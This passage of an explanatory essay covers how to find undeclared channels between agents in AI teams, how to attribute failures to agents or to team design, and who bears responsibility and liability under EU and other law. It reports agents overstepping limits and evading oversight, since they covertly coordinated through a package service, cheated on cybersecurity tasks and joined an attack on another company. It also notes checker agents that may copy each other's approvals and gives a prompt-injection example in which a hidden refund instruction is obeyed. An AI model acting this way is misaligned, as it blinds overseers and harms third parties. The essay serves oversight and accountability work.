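| Connection | Declared? | Observed? | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
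| Repairer 47 to repairer 50 | No | Yes, through a note | Probably harmless, but an error could spread this way |
| Checker 65 to checker 66 | No | Yes, through the test log | The second approval may not be independent |
| Repairer 47 to checker 66 | Yes | No | Checker 66 may have approved a repair it never opened |

The last two differences are serious together, because one of the two checkers may simply have followed the other. Neither would show in the script or in a list of approvals.

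This comparison can be made without reading every message. METR's reconstruction used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, but inspecting the shared resource would have cost far less. Based on a random sample, METR believes that more than 90 percent of the other entries in the part of the package service that held the board were related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that under 5 percent looked like ordinary use. Checking whether the service was mostly storing software packages would have revealed a problem, although this is easier to say in hindsight.

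The comparison can still miss a lot. It covers only the listed resources, so it misses any unlisted channel, and the July agents found several channels. If the agents share a login, the log may not show which one wrote an entry. A declared connection can also carry unintended content, such as an instruction in a reader's report for the repairer to skip the tests.

Message traffic also doesn't measure influence. METR tried to account for this by having a model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each message changed what its reader did. Agents can also behave alike without exchanging messages, since copies of one model with similar tasks tend to have similar ideas. On the board, two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently within about five hours of each other. There may have been no connection between them, and a log of reads and writes would show none.

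Finally, somebody has to act on the result. On June 27, eleven days before PHASEONE10841 posted its request, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognized that the agents were using the package service as an improvised message board. They had found an undeclared connection, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication. The company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, after fixing the vulnerability it had found. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this and other episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

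## Tracing a failure to an agent or to the design

Suppose the generated team of 76 agents reports that it has finished the login repairs, and a week later somebody downloads a customer's invoices without logging in. The engineers have the script, the composition record and a log of every message and edit, so they can reconstruct what each agent did. To decide what to change, they also need to know what would have happened if one agent had acted differently, or if the team had been designed differently.

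### The decisive error

Researchers call this work failure attribution, and most of them look for the decisive error. This is the earliest step in a failed run whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If Y(t) is the result when someone replaces step *t* with a correct one and lets the run continue, then:

t* = the smallest t for which Y(t) = success

Suppose a reader overlooks a missing login check. The script then doesn't start a repairer for that file, and the page stays accessible without a login. If the reader had reported the missing check, a repairer would have added it, so the reader's report is the decisive error.

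The damage often appears after the decisive error. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and then calls the refund function. Blaming the call would be a mistake, because it only carries out the decision made in the previous step.

The definition works well if a single mistake caused the failure, but not if there were two mistakes and either alone would have caused it. Suppose one repairer makes the login page require a login, and another breaks the function that verifies passwords. Nobody can log in, and correcting only one of the mistakes doesn't change that. By the definition, this run has no decisive error, even though both agents made serious mistakes.

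Other failures need two errors together, as when the Fixer in the three-role team writes a faulty repair and the Reviewer approves it. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure. The definition picks the Fixer because it acted earlier, so it can never blame a reviewer for approving someone else's mistake. Shah instead divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each error adds in every possible order. The Fixer's error adds nothing to the chance of failure if the Reviewer is careful, and raises it from 0 to 1 if the Reviewer is careless:

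½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

The Reviewer's share is also 0.5. Shah has validated the method only on artificial problems. In one where Shah knew that two steps were equally responsible, the method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45.

Chance causes more trouble in practice, because a failed run may succeed when rerun unchanged. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if any one of several replacements leads to success. If each rerun had a 20 percent chance of succeeding anyway, at least one of five reruns with useless replacements would succeed 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

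Shah avoids this by having the agent repeat a step many times and comparing how often the run fails. But repeating an early step also repeats everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore places the cause at the latest step where repeating the decision still measurably changes how often the run fails. For the faulty repair, this rule would place the cause at the Reviewer's step, if the Reviewer catches such repairs at least some of the time. Two reasonable definitions can therefore lead to different agents being blamed for the same failure.

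Sometimes no agent is at fault. Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, point out that a coding agent can fail because of an ambiguous specification, an unreliable test or a broken environment. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

### Naming the agent and the step

The standard test of failure attribution is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. A language model reads the log of a run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times, so a model can name the right agent but pick the wrong step. In the original experiments, the best method for each task named the right agent in 53.5 percent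 of cases and the right step in about 14 percent.

Those scores are now out of date, and they were partly a result of the test's design. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-built teams from 6 to 24 percent only by numbering the steps and adding a reminder of the instructions that the human annotators had followed. They also reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and considered the official answer uncertain in 14. GPT-5 found the official step in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the uncertain ones, though both groups are small.

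Nine of the uncertain runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, an orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the official step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

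Experts also disagree about where a run went wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs and differed in up to about 60 percent of cases, often because they had different ideas of a good strategy. One expert might expect the team to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Language models, when asked several times, gave answers that covered much of this range. The paper concludes that models had seemed poor at attribution largely because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

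That conclusion may be too general. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three annotators look for the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. At least two agreed in 98.2 percent of the customer-service runs and 91.9 percent of the software runs. Agreement between two of three is an easier standard to meet, since the third annotator could disagree every time, but the results suggest that many failures have a step that most people would pick as the critical error.

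A successor benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), relies much less on annotators' opinions. Its developers replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and insert one error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the run only if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, although *DeFA* (2026) notes that some have more than one acceptable answer.

By October 2026, models had become very good at the single-agent part of this test. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves those runs out because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", and uses only the 1,750 text runs with several agents. The original Who&When is less saturated. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method with the best step accuracy of those it compares, on both hand-built and generated teams, but every method's step accuracy is still much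 lower than its agent accuracy.

A high score on Who&When Pro is also weak evidence that a method can identify a faulty design. Each run in the benchmark succeeded before the developers inserted an error, so the team's design must have been adequate for that task. The benchmark can't include a team that failed because it lacked a necessary role.

### When every agent did its job

The stolen invoices are an example of such a failure. Four of the 40 route files, including file 31, send download requests to a shared helper, a separate file that finds and returns the document without checking whether the user has logged in. The designer model's script assigned each reader one route file to search for pages without a login check, but it didn't assign any agent to check the helper. Reader 31 and the readers of the other three files correctly reported that every page defined in their files had a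 login check.

Dividing the work differently could also have exposed the gap, for instance by having one reader follow each request from the address to the document. A connection that passed the name of every shared file to another reader could have exposed it too. With the original design, the team would still have failed even if every reader had done excellent work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that accidents can arise from interactions between components that all work as designed, so checking the components can't replace checking the whole system.

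Benchmarks that attribute each failure to one agent and one step cannot easily record a failure in the team's design. Who&When includes 126 runs of CaptainAgent, a system that assembles its own teams, but annotators still label each failure with a step and the agent that took it. They can blame the designer model's decision if the log contains it. Otherwise, they have to blame a missing role on whichever agent came closest to noticing the problem.

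Counting the designer model's script as the first step would create the opposite problem. Some other design, perhaps with ten checkers for every file, would have prevented almost any failure. Because the script comes first, engineers applying the definition would nearly always blame the designer model. A fairer comparison uses a specific alternative that costs a reasonable amount to run, which the engineers choose before they see how well it works.

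Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, give the best-known estimate of how often design is involved. They developed a list of 14 types of failure with the help of six human annotators, then used a language model to apply it to 1,642 runs from seven systems. They grouped the types into system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. System design accounts for 44.2 percent of the failures in the current version of the paper. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives the older shares of 41.8 percent for design, 36.9 percent for coordination and 21.3 percent for checking.

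The 44 percent of failures in the design group can't all be attributed to designers. The group includes cases where an agent disobeyed the task's specification, and Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that failures in this group may also reflect the limits of the underlying model. They also found that checking failures were frequent in successful runs, so finding one in a failed run doesn't establish that it caused the failure.

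Experiments by Cemri and colleagues are stronger evidence. They kept the model the same and changed the team's design, which raised success by 9.4 percent in one case and 15.6 percent in another. The better designs prevented some failures that an annotator reading the logs could easily have blamed on an agent.

Different designs may also tend to fail in different ways. In case studies from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that criticized one another's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view, while a chain of agents turned weak evidence into a confident forecast because later agents didn't check it. Each pattern comes from a single case, so it can only suggest where to look for the cause of a failure.

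### Testing the agents and the design separately

To separate the two kinds of fault, the engineers can change one thing at a time and run the team again:

1. They restore the original files in an isolated copy of the application, along with the script, models, settings and permissions.
2. They run the unchanged team many times to find out how often it fails anyway.
3. They keep the design and replace one agent's output with the best one that its instructions, tools and inputs allowed. The later agents then continue from there. They do this separately for each suspect.
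4. They keep the existing agents' models, instructions and tools, and change one feature of the design, such as a role, a connection or the division of work.
5. They compare the success rate after each change with that of the unchanged team.

If correcting an agent's output makes a clear difference, the agent made a mistake that mattered. If only changing the design makes a clear difference, the agents probably did what the old design allowed. Both changes may help, as when a repairer makes an error and the design includes no agent to catch it. The engineers should then also test both changes together, because one may make the other unnecessary.

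Most published work does not test the suspected cause of a failure by changing it and rerunning the task. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, complain that researchers commonly infer causes from finished transcripts instead.

Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, tests a suspected cause of failure by editing the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions and continuing the run from that point. It rescued 18 percent of failed attempts on one set of tasks and 28 percent on another, and it confirmed or refuted between 30 and 60 percent of the suspected causes. Sometimes several different edits could each rescue the same run, so a successful edit doesn't show that it fixed the only cause. DoVer also can't add abilities to the team, such as a tool for searching within a page if the web-browsing agent lacks one.

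Restoring a saved state doesn't always reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored five copies of each state with the same random seed, and in all 24 cases the five copies behaved identically. But the copies differed from the original run in nine cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 percent of the time, because the saved state did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position removed every difference. Engineers should therefore compare a restored run with the original, not just with other restored copies. The experiment used no language model, and the final scores never differed, so it doesn't show that such errors lead to wrong attributions.

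The engineers have to correct both what an agent reported and what it did to the files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment called ChainSWE, in which coding agents solved 58.9 percent of bugs when they started from a correct version of the software, but only 36.5 percent when they started from the results of earlier repairs. If the engineers correct a repairer's message but leave the file it damaged in place, the next agent may fail for the same reason.

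### The shared helper

For the stolen invoices, the engineers count a run as a success if nobody can download a document without logging in. They compare the unchanged team with three alternatives and run each version 30 times. One alternative replaces reader 31's report with one that mentions the helper, which is more than the reader's instructions required. Another adds a reader that examines ordinary route files a second time. This is a placebo, which helps to rule out that any additional agent would have solved the problem. The last adds a reader for shared code, and the script handles its findings like those of any other reader. The results here are invented:

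| Change | Successful runs |
|---|---:|
| None | 2 of 30 |
| Better report from reader 31 | 3 of 30 |
| Extra reader for ordinary route files | 2 of 30 |
| Extra reader for shared code | 26 of 30 |

The better report hardly helps because the repairer who receives it can edit only file 31. The repairer adds a check there, but the other three route files still lead to the unprotected helper. The success rate is 3 percentage points higher than the unchanged team's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −11 to 17, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Adding a reader for shared code raises the success rate by 80 points, with an interval of roughly 65 to 95.

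These results suggest that the design caused the original failure, and the log of that run supports this because no agent ever opened the helper. In the four runs that failed despite the new role, the engineers find that the new reader opened the helper but overlooked the problem, so those failures are an agent's error within a reasonable design.

Thirty runs are enough here only because the effect is so large. If the new role had raised the success rate from 50 to 70 percent, the engineers would have needed about 93 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 76 agents per run, that is more than 14,000 agents. For a less serious failure, a company may reasonably fix the most likely cause and accept some uncertainty.

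### One failure or many

A company that has used the same fixed team for years starts with much more evidence. Suppose the three-role team has run on 60 different applications. It failed on seven of the 15 with shared download code (47 percent) and two of the other 45 (4 percent), which strongly suggests that the team doesn't handle shared code well. The engineers can then add a role and see whether the next 15 such applications go better.

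Even with many failures, simple counts can mislead, so the engineers have to compare failures with opportunities to fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed 9,199 successful attacks on agents and found that 84.9 percent had arrived through replies from online services. But 84.6 percent of the tasks in the benchmark delivered the attack that way, so the figure is not evidence that such replies are especially dangerous. Similarly, a Fixer that takes most of a team's steps will probably appear in most of its failures.

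For a generated team that ran only once, the engineers start with a single failure, which is statistically compatible with any failure rate from about 2.5 to 100 percent. Results from the company's other generated teams may help a little, but those teams differed in many ways at once. If teams with an agent assigned to read shared code failed less often, the designer model may have added that agent because it had interpreted the request more accurately, and those teams might have failed less often even without that agent.

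The engineers can gather more evidence by rerunning the saved script, as in the helper example, but only if they also kept the original files and can still use the same models. Without the script, they can't hold the design constant. For a self-organizing team, they could assign the roles recorded in the log and run that arrangement repeatedly, but the agents would no longer be free to choose, and that freedom may have contributed to the failure.

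Finding the fault in a one-off team also has limited use by itself, because that team will never run again. If the engineers add an agent to read shared code to the old script, next month's script may leave it out. So they also need to regenerate the design, say 20 times. If 14 of the new scripts assign nobody to shared code, the engineers should change the designer model's instructions, or have a program reject any script that doesn't cover every file the routes can reach. If only one does, the original omission was probably bad luck, but checking each script for it may still be worthwhile because the check takes so little effort.

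## Who answers for a team that a model designed

The engineers now know that the script assigned no agent to the shared helper and that this omission let a stranger download a customer's invoices. They know what to change, but not who owes the customer an apology, compensation or an explanation. Different people or companies may owe each of these.

### Cause, blame, liability and explanation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility overlaps with several neighbouring ideas, including liability, accountability and causality. In the invoice case, it helps to separate four of them:

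| | Question | Answer for the stolen invoices |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Would it have happened without this act or omission? | Probably not, if the script had included a reader for shared code |
| **Blame** | Did a person do wrong, and could that person have known better? | An engineer who knew about the helper and approved the script anyway is more to blame than one who had no reason to suspect it |
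| **Liability** | Who has to pay compensation or a penalty? | Possibly the company, even if none of its employees did anything wrong |
| **Explanation** | Who has to give an account of what happened? | The company, which holds the logs and promised to keep the invoices private |

Rerunning the team with one change at a time can show only what caused a failure. A designer model can cause a leak, but nobody can sensibly fine it or demand an apology from it. An older edition of the same encyclopedia entry warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability. Anyone looking only for a party to sue may overlook the people who could explain the failure and prevent the next one.

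### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described a difficulty much older than language models, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The usual solutions are to hold either the people at the top or the whole organization responsible. Thompson rejected both as distortions and argued for judging each person's own contribution.

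In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds a person responsible for an outcome only if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Much of his argument limits the excuses that these conditions seem to allow.

One bad excuse is that somebody else would have done the same. Suppose either of two engineers on duty can approve the script, and the one who does says the other would have approved it anyway. If that excused the first engineer, it would also excuse the second, and nobody would be responsible for an approval that one of them gave. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have required it had no other act been enough to produce that outcome.

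Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. An oil company executive who didn't foresee that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure isn't excused if the executive should have known that such mistakes were likely, for example because the company rewarded speed. Thompson also advises describing the outcome precisely. It may be impossible to find one person who caused "the loss of the invoices", but it is much easier to find the person who was supposed to check that the script covered every file the routes could reach.

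Thompson acknowledges that this method has a limit. After a large disaster, the damage may far exceed the sum of what individuals did wrong. He therefore recommends appointing people in advance to monitor an organization's structure and correct its defects. If they fail, everyone knows whom to blame. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which can conflict because people often get inside knowledge from friends in the organization.

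*Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) applied the problem of many hands to computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability in the context of machine learning. Besides many hands, they are treating bugs as unavoidable, using the computer as a scapegoat, and owning software without accepting liability for it. The company's reply to its customer could easily include all four, by saying that several suppliers were involved, that AI makes mistakes, that the model chose the design, and that the software's licence excludes liability.

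However, the 76 agents don't themselves add to Thompson's problem of many hands, which concerns people who might each bear part of the responsibility. The agents make the log longer, but the people are the same whether the script starts three agents or 76, unless the larger team also uses models or tools from more companies.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. Normally, a machine's manual describes how it will behave, and an operator who starts the machine accepts responsibility for the consequences. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that changes its own rules while in use fits neither case.

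One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the system would learn in that building. Even a proof that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum doesn't rule out mistakes before then. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer isn't responsible for this failure. But he concedes in a footnote that it might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. That would close part of the gap in responsibility, because the manufacturer would answer for its earlier decision to sell them that way.

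Matthias also describes how programmers gradually lose control as programming methods change. They can inspect every line of an ordinary program, but they can learn what a neural network does only by testing it. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program, which puts a layer of machine-written code between the programmer and the product.

A designer model also adds such a layer, but engineers can read and correct an orchestration script before it runs. They can't read the neural network inside each agent, and the fixed team of Scanner, Fixer and Reviewer has the same networks. By Matthias's reasoning, most of the responsibility gap would therefore come from using language models at all and would remain if people designed the team. A self-organizing team is a harder case because there is no complete design to read until the work is over.

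Matthias doesn't accept statistics as an answer. He writes that even if 97 percent of elevators work almost perfectly, this is no guarantee against an error. He is right, but responsibility doesn't require a guarantee. If a company regenerates its script several times and finds that most versions ignore shared code, it can't know whether the next version will too, but it knows enough to check.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

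Applied to a generated team, Matthias's conditions lead to an argument with four steps:

1. A person is responsible for a result only if that person had control over it and knew enough about it.
2. No person chose the team's roles.
3. Therefore, no person had control over the team's result or knew enough about it.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for it.

The first step is roughly right about blame, but wrong about liability and explanation. Many laws make companies pay for damage that was nobody's fault, and a company can owe its customers an explanation of something it couldn't control. So even if the other steps were sound, the argument would show only that nobody is to blame.

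The second step is true of the login repairs, since the designer model decided to use readers, repairers and checkers. But people made many other choices. An engineer asked for a new script instead of using a saved one, and wrote the request. The company set the agents' permissions, decided which tests the repaired application had to pass and put the application online. Somebody approved the script or chose a setting that skipped the approval prompt. Thompson's first condition covers omissions as well as acts, so it covers skipping the prompt too.

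The third step doesn't follow from the second, because choosing roles is only one way to control a result. An engineer who removes the agents' permission to edit has more control over the files than one who names every agent but lets them all edit. The company could also have kept the repaired application offline until someone tried to download a document without logging in. That test would have exposed the unprotected helper regardless of the roles the model invented.

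The argument demands too much knowledge. By Thompson's standard, the company only had to foresee the kind of mistake, and it had good reason to expect that a generated script might leave out necessary work. But "kind" can't be too broad, because if it were enough to know that AI sometimes fails, everyone who used it would be to blame for every failure. A reasonable test is whether the foreseeable mistake suggests a particular precaution. For example, if the script may ignore files that the routes depend on, the company can compare it with a list of those files. A general worry that the agents may get something wrong suggests almost no precaution.

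Whether the July attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable depends on how it is described. OpenAI's responders had noticed an earlier message board in June, so the company couldn't reasonably claim that unauthorized communication between agents was unforeseeable. It could more plausibly claim that it couldn't have foreseen 700 agents attacking another company, although the agents organized that attack partly through the same kind of communication.

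In some cases, though, perhaps nobody is to blame. Suppose only one script in 20 leaves out shared code, the company checks every script with a well-tested program, an engineer also reads it carefully, and the helper still goes unnoticed. Matthias compares such cases to a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Society doesn't blame the technician, and it shares the cost, for example through insurance or taxes. The people in the login example are excused because they took reasonable precautions. If they hadn't, the fact that a model wrote the roles would not excuse them.

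### Why an organization chart doesn't settle it

A fixed team doesn't solve the problem either, even though its chart assigns every task to a role. In a human organization, a reviewer who approves a faulty repair can explain the decision, apologize, lose a bonus or learn to be more careful. An agent called "Reviewer" can produce text that looks like an explanation or an apology, but it has no money, job or reputation to lose, so its title describes its task without making it answerable to anybody.

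Technical papers can unintentionally encourage this confusion. *Auditable Agents*, for example, allows a "responsible component" as the answer to an audit. It also notes that when several agents produce a result together, the auditor needs to recover a network of contributions, not just a chain of delegation. This helps find the cause, but if the answer is "agent 31", the company still has to find the people who decided how to use and supervise that agent.

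Surapani and colleagues define people's roles more clearly. They arrange the parties in five layers: the human user, the operator or deployer, the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the tools. Authority starts with the human user, and the deployer, who configures the agents and provides their login credentials, takes on operational responsibility. The orchestrator and sub-agents exercise only the authority that somebody passed to them. A company can therefore have a clear chart of a team's agents without knowing which employee is in charge of them.

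A fixed design makes it easier to find the people who answer for it. They wrote it, can explain why it has three roles, and may have seen it fail before. If the three-role team has often failed on applications with shared download code, the person in charge of it can hardly claim not to have known the risk the next time. This advantage fades if the designers have left and nobody has taken over, a problem Thompson describes in human organizations.

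A company can get some of the same advantage with generated teams by following Thompson's advice and putting a named person in charge of the designer model. That person would decide on its instructions and permissions, test samples of its scripts, and have the authority to stop using it. They would be accountable for how the model assigns roles, even though they wouldn't choose the roles for each task themselves.

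### The person who clicked "approve"

When responsibility for an accident is unclear, it may fall on whoever was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame despite having limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off water to part of the cooling system. A valve then opened to release pressure and jammed, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator, and the operators, misled by another reading, shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

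Elish doesn't deny that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that the blame stopped with them. Managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe, and designers had built a control room that gave poor information. She sees the same pattern in newer technology. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced possible criminal charges, and prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish chose well-known accidents to explain her concept, so they can't show how often blame is misplaced in this way.

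The engineer who approved the login script could easily become a moral crumple zone, because the approval is the only entry in the record with a person's name, a time and a clear "yes". But reading the script would not have revealed that the helper existed. To judge the engineer fairly, the company should ask what the prompt displayed, how long the engineer had to read it, whether they could look at the application's other files, and whether refusing was a realistic option. Many developers approve some actions without close review, so a company that relies on approval alone has chosen a weak safeguard.

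But the concept shouldn't excuse everyone who clicks "approve". An engineer who had plenty of time, knew about the helper and skipped the review to leave early had enough control to deserve some of the blame.

### Four parties and the stolen invoices

Suppose one company develops the designer model, another provides the coding tool that runs its scripts, a third uses both to repair its web application, and an employee of the third approves the script. (A single company can be both model developer and tool provider, as Anthropic is for Claude Code.)

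| Party | What it controls | What would put it at fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | The model's training and the description of its known weaknesses | Knowing that the model's scripts often leave out shared code, but neither correcting nor disclosing this |
| **Tool provider** | The runtime, its limits, the approval prompt and the available logs | Hiding failed readers from users, or displaying a prompt that omits what they need to judge |
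| **Deploying company** | The choice to use a generated team, the permissions, the tests and the release | Putting the application online without testing whether strangers can download documents |
| **Approving employee** | Whether to approve, within the time, information and authority available | Ignoring a visible problem or approving without the review that the company required |

In the example, the deploying company bears the most responsibility. It knew its application best, and a simple test before release would have caught the leak. It also owes its customers an explanation, even if it later seeks compensation from its suppliers.

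Different facts would change the answer. If hundreds of customers had told the model developer about the same omission, the developer would bear more of the blame. If reader 31 had crashed and the tool had reported the file as clean, the tool provider might be mainly at fault. The employee could bear none of the blame or a good deal of it. An auditor can use the composition record to tell these situations apart, but must still judge what each party should have done.

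### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that select job applicants. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports the new dates.

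Ordinary software maintenance isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the team for the login repairs would normally remain outside these rules even after 2027. But suppose the same company sells a system in which a designer model creates a new team for each job vacancy to rank the applicants. The Act calls the company that develops and sells this system its provider, and an employer that uses it a deployer. These rules would then matter:

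| Rule | Main requirement | Does it address changes in the team? |
|---|---|---|
| **Logging (Article 12)** | The system automatically records events that help identify risks and substantial modifications | Partly. A new agent might be such an event, but the article doesn't require a list of agents or their creators |
| **Storage (Articles 19 and 26)** | Providers and deployers keep the logs under their control for at least six months | No. A complete record and a useless one can both last six months |
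| **Human oversight (Article 14)** | People can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it | Only indirectly. The article doesn't require anyone to approve each new team |
| **Deployers' duties (Article 26)** | Employers follow the instructions for use, appoint competent overseers and monitor the system | Only if the provider's instructions restrict how the team may change |
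| **Explanation (Article 86)** | Employers explain the system's role in certain decisions to the people affected | No, although a different team for each vacancy could make this harder |

The Act comes closest to the problem in its rules on substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change after the system reaches the market that meets the following condition:

substantial modification = not planned in the initial assessment AND (affects compliance OR changes the intended purpose)

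A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, but changes that the provider planned in advance do not. Suppose the initial assessment covers teams of two to ten agents in which a second agent checks each ranking. Using four agents for one vacancy and nine for the next would stay within the plan. Using a team without a checker would fall outside it and could make the rankings less accurate, which might affect compliance.

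It's less clear how the Act's special rule for planned changes applies. The rule, in Article 43, covers systems that "continue to learn" after they reach the market, if the provider determined the changes beforehand and described them in the technical documentation. A designer model that writes a new team for each vacancy may not be learning, because its weights stay the same. But the Act's introduction describes learning more broadly, as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions, which might include choosing a new team. The same passage gives a change of software architecture as an example of what may require a new assessment.

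A provider could also reasonably argue that creating a new team is part of how the system operates and doesn't modify it, but the system would still need an assessment. If the designer model may create any team, the provider has to establish that the system meets the requirements with every team the model could create. This should be much easier if only a few arrangements are permitted.

Under Article 25, an employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and takes on the provider's duties, if the system remains high-risk. Rewriting the designer model's instructions so that it leaves the checker out of its teams could count as such a modification. The article clearly applies when the employer makes the change, but how it applies is unclear if the model drops the checker without being asked. Article 25 also requires the provider and its component suppliers to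 agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Such agreements can reduce the problem of many hands before anything goes wrong.

### Paying for the damage

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, even if nobody was at fault. If a bad repair makes a web application delete a customer's private photos, the customer only has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The company that sells the application is liable whether an employee or 76 agents wrote the faulty line.

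The Directive also largely rejects Matthias's excuse for the manufacturer. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to learn or acquire new features, and the Directive's introduction states that manufacturers should remain liable for harm from products they designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour. Manufacturers can still defend themselves by proving that nobody, not just the manufacturer, could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence.

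A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, also counts as a manufacturer. This rule can cover a change to an agent team, but only if the change is large enough. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence that it has, and may presume a defect if the company refuses, but the rules on evidence don't require the company to create a record of the team's members. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the customer has shown to be likely, if the technology is so complex that the customer would find it excessively difficult to prove the case.

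The Directive wouldn't help the customer whose invoices leaked. Only individuals can claim under it, and privacy violations or purely financial losses aren't enough by themselves. If the invoices contain personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is more useful. It requires the company to protect the data appropriately and to be able to show that it did. A person who suffers damage from a violation can claim compensation, and the company is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. All of this holds whether the team was fixed or generated.

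Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, so the law doesn't decide which of the four parties has to pay.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's digital ministry announced a governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). It recommends limiting agents' autonomy and access to tools from the start, making people meaningfully accountable for them, using technical controls throughout their lifecycle, and helping users act responsibly. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally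 accountable for what their agents do, including agents supplied by others.

Limits on access suit a changing team well because a company can enforce them without knowing which agents will be in it. The recommendation to require human approval at important points is less certain to help. If the company requires approval only for actions such as payments or deletions, a designer model can remove the checker from a team without anyone's approval. To prevent this, the company has to require approval for certain changes to the team as well, and decide which employee may give it.

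## Whether designing a team for each task is worth it

Approving changes to a team takes people's time. A company that lets a designer model create a new team for every task should therefore know what it gains, and whether a simpler arrangement would do nearly as well.

Suppose the company repairs login checks in many different applications. It has four options:

1. **A hand-written team.** Engineers write the Scanner, Fixer and Reviewer and use them for every application.
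2. **A frozen design from a search.** Engineers test the best design from a search such as AFlow's and freeze it.
3. **A choice among a few approved designs.** Engineers approve perhaps five designs, including one for applications with a lot of shared code, and a program picks one for each job.
4. **A new design for every task.** The designer model writes a script for each application.

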